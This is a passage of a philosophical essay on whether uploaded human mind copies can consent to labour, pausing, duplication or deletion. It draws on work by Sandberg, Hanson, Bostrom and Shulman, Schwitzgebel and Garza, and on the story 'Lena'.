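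Courts are similarly reluctant to make people work. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court stopped the opera singer Johanna Wagner from singing at a rival theater, but the judge acknowledged that he could not make her sing for Lumley, the manager she had a contract with. Employers can sometimes claim money from a worker who leaves early, but a copy who owns nothing would have little to pay with, and the company should take that into account before making copies.

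### Damaged copies and preserved brains

Among uploads, a close counterpart to Margo is a flawed human emulation, not the spur. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers what researchers would owe to such an emulation. A flawed scan could produce someone who is confused, in constant distress, or unable to form or express any wishes. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg wrote that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human in such a state, we may not do it to the emulation either. He saw that this could leave researchers looking after many "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure.

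Sandberg also raises the possibility that people will write advance directives about their emulations, which he thinks would work much like ordinary ones. Ana might ask the company to end any copy too damaged to understand where she is. If such a copy wakes up cheerful and enjoys music but can't follow a conversation, the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser applies directly to her. Unlike Margo's doctors, the company could pause the copy and keep the file until someone could repair it. This would end any suffering without making the loss permanent. But Sandberg recognizes that storing an emulation forever would be no different from deleting it, and he asks whether stored emulations might have a right to run occasionally.

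He found milder changes harder to judge. Ana might not want a copy with an altered personality to succeed her, and might ask the company to end it. But that copy could be fully competent and regard its new personality as the right one. The directive then fails for the same reason as the deletion clause, because the copy can be asked what it wants.

By contrast, nobody can ask a cryonics patient what she wants. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) lists three ways the cryonics organization Alcor might revive the people it stores: repairing the preserved tissue in place, scanning it to restore the person from the data, and emulation. A patient who would accept a repaired body might not accept becoming an upload, and what she wrote before she died may be the only evidence of her wishes. Those wishes should therefore decide whether anyone starts an emulation, though once the emulation is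 running and competent, it can state its own wishes.

Some people in the field expect no conflict between the original and the copy. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reasoned that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving in this way would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. That is plausible at first, but if Ana tends to change her mind when she learns more, a faithful copy of her will too. The survey also mentions a worry that an upload could be running on an operating system that belongs to someone who may not have its interests at heart. A copy that discovered this might lose its enthusiasm for surviving.

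*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a science-fiction document, imagines an agreement that covers all later copies. Members of the public can run LoadBear, an em, on their own hardware, under terms that extend to any em built from the same data that still counts as a LoadBear. Users who want to alter a running copy's mind need permission, which the FAQ says should be easy to get because LoadBear wants to run. Even this unusually permissive arrangement includes a request for present consent. An em that no longer counts as a LoadBear becomes a derivative work under LoadBear's copyright. It is then someone else's property, even though it has the strongest claim never to have agreed to the terms.

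### The four acts again

Earlier wishes matter most when a copy is paused, because she cannot object. The company should follow the latest wishes it knows of, which may differ from those in Ana's agreement. If a spur says at 9:30 that she doesn't want to end, and the company pauses her at 9:40, her silence after that doesn't allow the company to rely on Ana's signature instead. Pausing a copy who is awake and objecting is harder to justify, but she loses less than she would by deletion if someone restarts her. A short maintenance pause that she agreed to beforehand is perhaps the closest an upload comes to the passenger over the Atlantic. A pause with no end date would need her agreement at the time.

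Whether an objection can stop duplication depends on which Ana makes it. If the scan left the original unharmed and she changes her mind before the company has started any copies, the company should not run the scan, because she is the only person there is to ask. Once a copy is running, the original can still object to further copies, but she can't withdraw consent on the existing copy's behalf or have that copy deleted because she regrets agreeing. A running copy may also refuse to be duplicated. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes a right for emulations to copy themselves or not. The company could respect the copy's refusal and still get its extra worker by loading the original scan, made when Ana was willing. The refusing copy has no obvious authority over a file that split off before she formed her objection. The new copy will also be free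 to refuse, and probably will if she learns what the last one learned.

A copy may refuse labor at any time, for the reasons that let Wagner refuse to sing. But unlike Wagner, a copy may depend on her employer's hardware to keep running. If she has nowhere else to run, the company can truthfully tell her that she is free to quit and that it will switch her off if she does. Few employers have to support people who leave, but this company created a worker who depends on it completely. Bostrom and Shulman's view that creators owe consideration to the minds they make seems to require more than warning her before shutting her down. At a minimum, the company should store her, run her slowly or let her move to another host.

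Deletion is the hardest case for the company because nobody is left to compensate if the company is wrong. People who choose an assisted death can still change their minds. Oregon's law, for example, lets a patient rescind the request at any time, whatever their mental state. Black's *Novel beings and assisted nonexistence* examines how assisted-dying laws might apply to new kinds of beings who want to end their own existence. An upload who asks for deletion would be such a being, but a spur who now asks for another hour would not, even if she asked for deletion yesterday.

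Respecting her refusal need not cost much. Forethought's *Project Ideas* suggests that developers might reasonably spend about 0.1 percent of the cost of running an AI on preserving its final state. For 1,000 spurs, that would be about the cost of running one of them for the hour. The company might be tempted to avoid even this cost by pausing every spur at 9:57, before any of them could complain, and then deleting the files. It would have no refusals on record only because it had deliberately avoided asking.

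### The retirement lottery

The deletion clause looks stronger when copies agree to it among themselves and each stands to gain. Slate Star Codex reports that in *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes copies who pool their retirement savings and then all disappear except one, chosen at random. Suppose 1,000 copies of Ana have $10 each, running a copy at full human speed costs $100 a year, and a safe bond pays 1 percent. The pooled $10,000 earns $100 a year, so the remaining copy can live at full speed on the interest.

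The alternative is for every Ana to retire and run slowly. Each Ana's $10 earns ten cents a year, which pays for a thousandth of full speed. Together, the thousand slow Anas have as much experience as the one fast Ana. If their computers survive for twenty years, the lottery gives one Ana twenty years of retirement, while slow running gives each of the thousand about a week. It would not be foolish to prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of the twenty years.

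Suppose one of the losers refuses to be deleted. She was competent when she entered, she knew the odds, and she would have kept the money if she had won. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit when others restrict their freedom under shared rules owe the same restraint in return. She had her chance at the prize because 999 others accepted the risk, and if some of them have already been deleted, she has taken advantage of them and nobody can now put that right. The other entrants have a much stronger complaint against her than the company has against its spur, who never had a chance to win anything.

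The complaint supports a claim to her $10, but less clearly a claim to her life. The winner needs the losers' stakes, but would be no poorer if the losers were kept in storage. If losers could instead take back their stakes and retire slowly, one refusal would reduce the prize to $9,990, and 999 refusals would leave the winner with only the $10 she started with. Fairness therefore gives the others good reason to insist that losers forfeit the money, even though a refuser would then have only charity to live on.

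Bone marrow donation suggests that fairness to others doesn't justify force. Before a transplant, doctors destroy the patient's own marrow, and if the donor then backs out, the patient will probably die. Donors know this when they agree. Withdrawing at that stage would be a terrible thing to do, but the law still doesn't let anyone take the marrow by force. The Anas have a weaker case for force than the patient does, since nobody in the lottery has to die for another to live.

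They could avoid the problem by changing the order of events. Each Ana confirms that she wants to take part, and anyone who doesn't leaves with her $10. The rest then go to sleep, a computer draws the number, and only the winner wakes up. No loser learns that she has lost, so none refuses, and each one's last stated decision was to take part. Similarly, a surgeon may rely on a patient's consent to an operation even though the patient can't withdraw it under anesthetic. It would still be right to ask every copy separately just before the pause, even if the upload they came from had already entered them all.

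## Consent from people selected, or minds designed, to agree

Suppose Ana's company asks every copy of her for consent before giving her work and again before deleting her, and stores any copy who refuses. In a year, none refuses. Ordinarily that would be good evidence that the copies don't mind, but it is much weaker evidence if the company also decided who would be there to answer.

### Picking the docile

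In July 2016, Caplan predicted that most ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He argued that people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human, so the law would not protect ems. Whoever controlled the first scans would decide, out of self-interest, which brains to copy and what the copies woke up to. In his view, the only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is that employers can't tell how much each one could do if pushed. Copying would solve that problem, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they managed, and threaten all the others with horrible pain unless they did as much. Revolt would be unlikely, because owners would copy docile people, much as farmers breed docile animals. Caplan calls this a great outcome, but only because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

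A copy who works to avoid torture has not consented, even if she tells the company she has. She may have consented if she works because she has always done what people told her, and an owner who chose docile enough people to copy would never need threats. Matt Cederholm, a reader commenting on Caplan's post, thought such selection might remove the moral problem altogether, since some people surely enjoy servitude and an owner could copy them.

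Hanson answered Caplan in *The Future of Slavery*, mostly on grounds of efficiency. Owners who took full control of people's pain, actions and income could make them row galleys, dig silver or pick cotton. Complex jobs depend more on motivation, so owners who wanted complex work tended to allow slaves some discretion and a share of their earnings. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so full control would be profitable in only a few parts of the economy, and ordinary debt would be enough elsewhere. He also found little sign that employers today, or slaveholders in the past, valued docility much. Docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive.

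Low wages might protect ems too, by making oversight unprofitable, but they also make docile copies more attractive to owners, because a docile copy doesn't need an overseer. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that an em may earn barely more than it costs to run. If the margin were 0.1 percent, monitoring that cost another 0.1 percent would use up the owner's entire profit. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, added that a human owner who checked on ems once a day would be leaving them alone for three or four of their own years at a time. Both are good reasons to expect few overseers.

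Hanson also concedes that where slavery is legal, copies of a single productive enslaved em could fill "a whole slave sector". He concludes that demand for slaves matters far more than supply. The rarity of willing slaves is therefore no protection against slavery. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 engineers refuse to sign the company's agreement because of the deletion clause. One signs cheerfully, and the company makes a million copies of her. A survey of its workforce would then find unanimous support for the clause, even though nearly everyone who was offered the agreement had refused it.

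### What the other 9,999 lose

Nothing is obviously wrong with the cheerful engineer's own consent. Navies look for submariners who don't mind confined spaces, and nobody thinks this weakens the sailors' consent. If she understands the clause, means what she says and enjoys her life, the company doesn't seem to wrong her by searching hard for someone like her.

The search does change what a refusal can achieve. When most people turn down a job, the employer has to improve it, and even those who would have taken it on worse terms benefit. An employer who can fill every vacancy with copies of one willing person need not improve the job. This may be why Bostrom and Shulman, after giving their rule against putting an AI to work without its informed consent, warn that such consent does not reliably protect the AI's interests, even if the AI is as capable as a human adult. They worry particularly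 about engineered consent, and about an unusually compliant individual who meets market demand by copying itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

The US Supreme Court dealt with a small version of this problem in *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985). A religious organization staffed its businesses with followers who received food and shelter but no wages. Some of them testified that they were volunteers and did not want wages. The Court held that the minimum wage law covered them anyway. If workers could opt out by saying they worked voluntarily, employers might pressure them to say so, and the exception would push down wages at competing businesses. The Court did not have to decide that the followers were insincere. A similar rule for copies would not have to treat the cheerful engineer as confused or servile, and it would protect both her and the people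 she undercuts.

She may need the protection herself. Bostrom and Shulman think creators should aim for minds that will approve of having been created, but should avoid creating one that is likely to be miserable even if it would approve. People sometimes agree to a wretched life because they think they deserve no better, and a company that screens thousands of candidates for someone willing to sign is quite likely to find such a person.

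### Servants who want to serve

A company that could design minds from scratch would not have to search for people who would agree. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) argues against building minds that have the moral status of humans and will cheerfully serve or die for them. One of its examples, from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, is a talking cow that recommends its own rump to diners and takes offense when one of them orders a salad. Others include Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile; Disposable Comrade, a soldier who has plans for after the war but will jump on a grenade to spare a human even a small risk; and Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that spends its three-day life diving ecstatically into the sun to collect data.

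The diner's friends tell him that eating this cow is more ethical than eating one that never agreed to be eaten. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that the cow's abilities make it the diners' equal, yet it values its life less than their brief pleasure in a steak. They say it lacks self-respect and blame whoever designed it. They propose that designers give any such mind "an appropriate appreciation of its own value and moral status", as well as time to explore other values and perhaps change its own. The cow never had that chance, so they doubt that it can really consent.

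According to Schwitzgebel and Garza, the philosopher Steve Petersen sees nothing wrong with creating designed servants if they enjoy their work and their desires are coherent enough to survive careful reflection. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes his thought experiment about a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order. Petersen thinks it is permissible to order someone who wants above all to serve.

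Petersen's defence of willing servitude is harder to dismiss than the cow example suggests. Nobody chooses their first desires, and people who happen to love washing dishes are not slaves to whatever made them that way. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024), in *Digital Minds*, list willing servitude as an open research question, partly because it is hard to explain satisfactorily why creating happy servants would be wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza have a good reply about Robo-Jeeves, who must change his mind whenever his owner does so for no reason. He therefore cannot think independently about what to value, and may fail Petersen's own test of reflection. An artificial person who simply loves laundry would pass it. But Petersen defends only servitude, so even if he is right, his argument does not justify creating the cow.

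An unaltered copy of Ana is in a better position to consent than any of these minds, because nobody designed her to agree. Schwitzgebel and Garza contrast Sun Probe with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school and becomes a solar scientist before choosing the same fatal mission. They think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own than Sun Probe's. Ana's copies resemble Second Probe because they remember decades in which she could have come to want something else.

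Whether a spur who agrees to end has enough self-respect depends on why she agrees. Sun Probe has to die to get its data, but the company could get its bridge reports and still store the spurs. If a spur agrees because she thinks her life matters less than a small storage bill, she is uncomfortably like the cow. But she may instead think that losing her hour would be like forgetting one of Hanson's parties. That is a belief about identity, and she can hold it without thinking little of herself. The company could test whether she holds it by asking if she would be equally content for it to keep her and end the Ana who spent the hour at breakfast. It should also ask the Ana at breakfast the same question.

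### Changing Ana's mind for her

The company might find it easier to adjust a copy's preferences after the scan. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss a similar case, new AIs that people might design to support human rights and privileges. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it will consent, and they compare the designers to parents. Parents routinely teach their children values, but editing an embryo's genes to give the child particular inclinations would be more controversial. Even if the editing were safe, it would bypass the child's own mind and will.

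Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the child and the AI. First, parents can leave an embryo unaltered, whereas programmers have to give a new mind some preferences and may as well choose ones with good results. Second, a child might have deeper inclinations that the engineered desire would frustrate. Designers could perhaps give an AI a more unified mind, or add the desire subtly enough to avoid inner conflict.

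Neither reply helps Ana's company, which has the default option of leaving her scan as it is. A new indifference to deletion would also have to coexist with Ana's lifetime of attachments to people and plans. The comparison with parents is too favorable to the company, because an embryo has no wishes to override. Altering Ana so that she will agree is more like secretly drugging her. Sun Probe knows how it came by its values, but the altered copy would remember decades of making up her own mind and would mistake the company's change for one of her own conclusions.

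Bradley and Saad describe a longer process of this kind, in which a company called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, from the scans of thousands of eager volunteers, then spends millions of subjective years training her to be safe and useful. The volunteers agreed to the scans, but none of them is Emma. Bradley and Saad think that even if OpenMind trained her to work happily without pay, it would still be exploiting her, because it controls her completely and has shaped the attitudes that make her happy to do it.

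They are also pessimistic about getting Emma's consent to the training itself. The training that produces her consent has to begin before she can give it. OpenMind deceives her about her situation to test how she behaves, so she can't be well informed. Seriously harming someone for other people's benefit also requires unusually good evidence of consent, as when somebody offers a kidney to a stranger. And Emma's mind changes so much during training that her agreement at one stage doesn't show she would agree at the next.

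Ana exists before any alteration and could ask for one, so she avoids the problem of where to begin. People often wish they had different desires. Bostrom and Shulman count protection from temptation and steadier commitments among the benefits of being able to edit a mind. They also warn that someone may misjudge a change and then not want to undo it, because their new motives lead them to keep it. As one safeguard, they suggest letting earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of later changes and approve or veto them.

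Suppose Ana agrees to let the company dull her fear of ending. It alters one copy, waits a month, and wakes a version of Ana saved before the change to meet that copy. The saved Ana might notice things the altered copy no longer cares about, such as that she has stopped making plans. If the saved Ana is horrified, she can reasonably stop the company from altering anyone else. But she can't have the altered copy changed back if that copy is competent and refuses. The company also controls the saved states, so it could wake one Ana after another until one approved, unless someone outside the company counted how many it woke. Saved states also don't help when the company selects people who were already compliant. The cheerful engineer was just as compliant before her scan, so an earlier version of her would approve of everything.

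### Practicing the question

A company can get the answer it wants without picking a compliant person or altering anyone. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experimenters could use exact copies to find a mind's psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. Ana's company could word the deletion clause differently for each of a thousand copies, then use whichever wording worked best. It could also start every copy from a scan made on one of her better days. OpenMind discovers that Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. A copy who agrees under these conditions may be sincere, but she doesn't know that the company has heard many earlier copies refuse.

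She is also in a poor position to bargain. Chomanski uses a definition on which people are vulnerable if they need something to flourish, can get it from only one source, and depend on that source's discretion. He compares a scientist who creates an emulation to someone who can press a button to change the personality of a person with an implant, or kill them. Most of us would be suspicious of any agreement between the person with the button and the person with the implant, even if neither had mentioned the button.

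Chomanski proposes that emulations could spend their earnings on protection agencies that compete for their business, or choose which country to belong to. He adds that if a person survives uploading, they could hire an agency before the scan. Ana would do much better to sign with an agency than to sign the deletion clause, since an agency could keep its own record of what the company asked and how often copies refused. But for most copies, the proposal works only if they want protection and have the time and money to find and pay for it. A spur has an hour and may have no wages, and a company that selects for docility will end up with copies who never think to look for protection.

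### Acevedo in "Lena"

"Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, includes selection, deception and practiced questions. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first human brain scan that could be run successfully. The title alludes to a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades to test image processing. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what companies would do, but it is a useful test of consent because its subject volunteered.

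Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, lets researchers scan his brain in 2031. His copies wake up excited and guess that they are there for one of two experiments the laboratory had already scheduled, which suggests that he had agreed to a kind of research he knew well. For eighteen years he keeps some control. Laboratories make more than 80 duplicates, each with permission from him or from an organization he founded to manage the rights. Then he learns that people are sharing the image and experimenting on it without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how others use it. The scan becomes the most widely copied in the world, and operators use it for menial jobs such as running warehouse drones. Acevedo comes to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted.

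Most other uploads in the story wake up terrified, and operators use procedures with names like "red-washing" to force them to cooperate. Acevedo's copies don't need this, because his scan predates any general understanding of what happens to uploads. Operators have found by trial and error that he works best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious of how good the simulation is, and a much later one makes him ask what has happened to the world. They say the original Acevedo is absent because he is overworked. If they have to reveal the real year, they say he is enjoying his retirement, since copies who learn he is dead become withdrawn and reluctant to work.

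Ordinarily, nobody has altered or threatened these copies. They are competent and keen to help, so a company that asked each of them for permission would collect many sincere agreements. None of these would be valid consent, because each copy would be agreeing to take part in an experiment in 2033 that does not exist.

A broader agreement in 2031 would not have helped the operators. If Acevedo had agreed to every possible use of his scan without knowing what the uses would be, his copies would not know either when they woke up. If he had known, they would remember it and would probably wake up as frightened as copies of other people. The copies say they would like to talk to the original Acevedo. While he was alive, he could have told them why he wanted them deleted, so the operators had good reason to keep him away from them.
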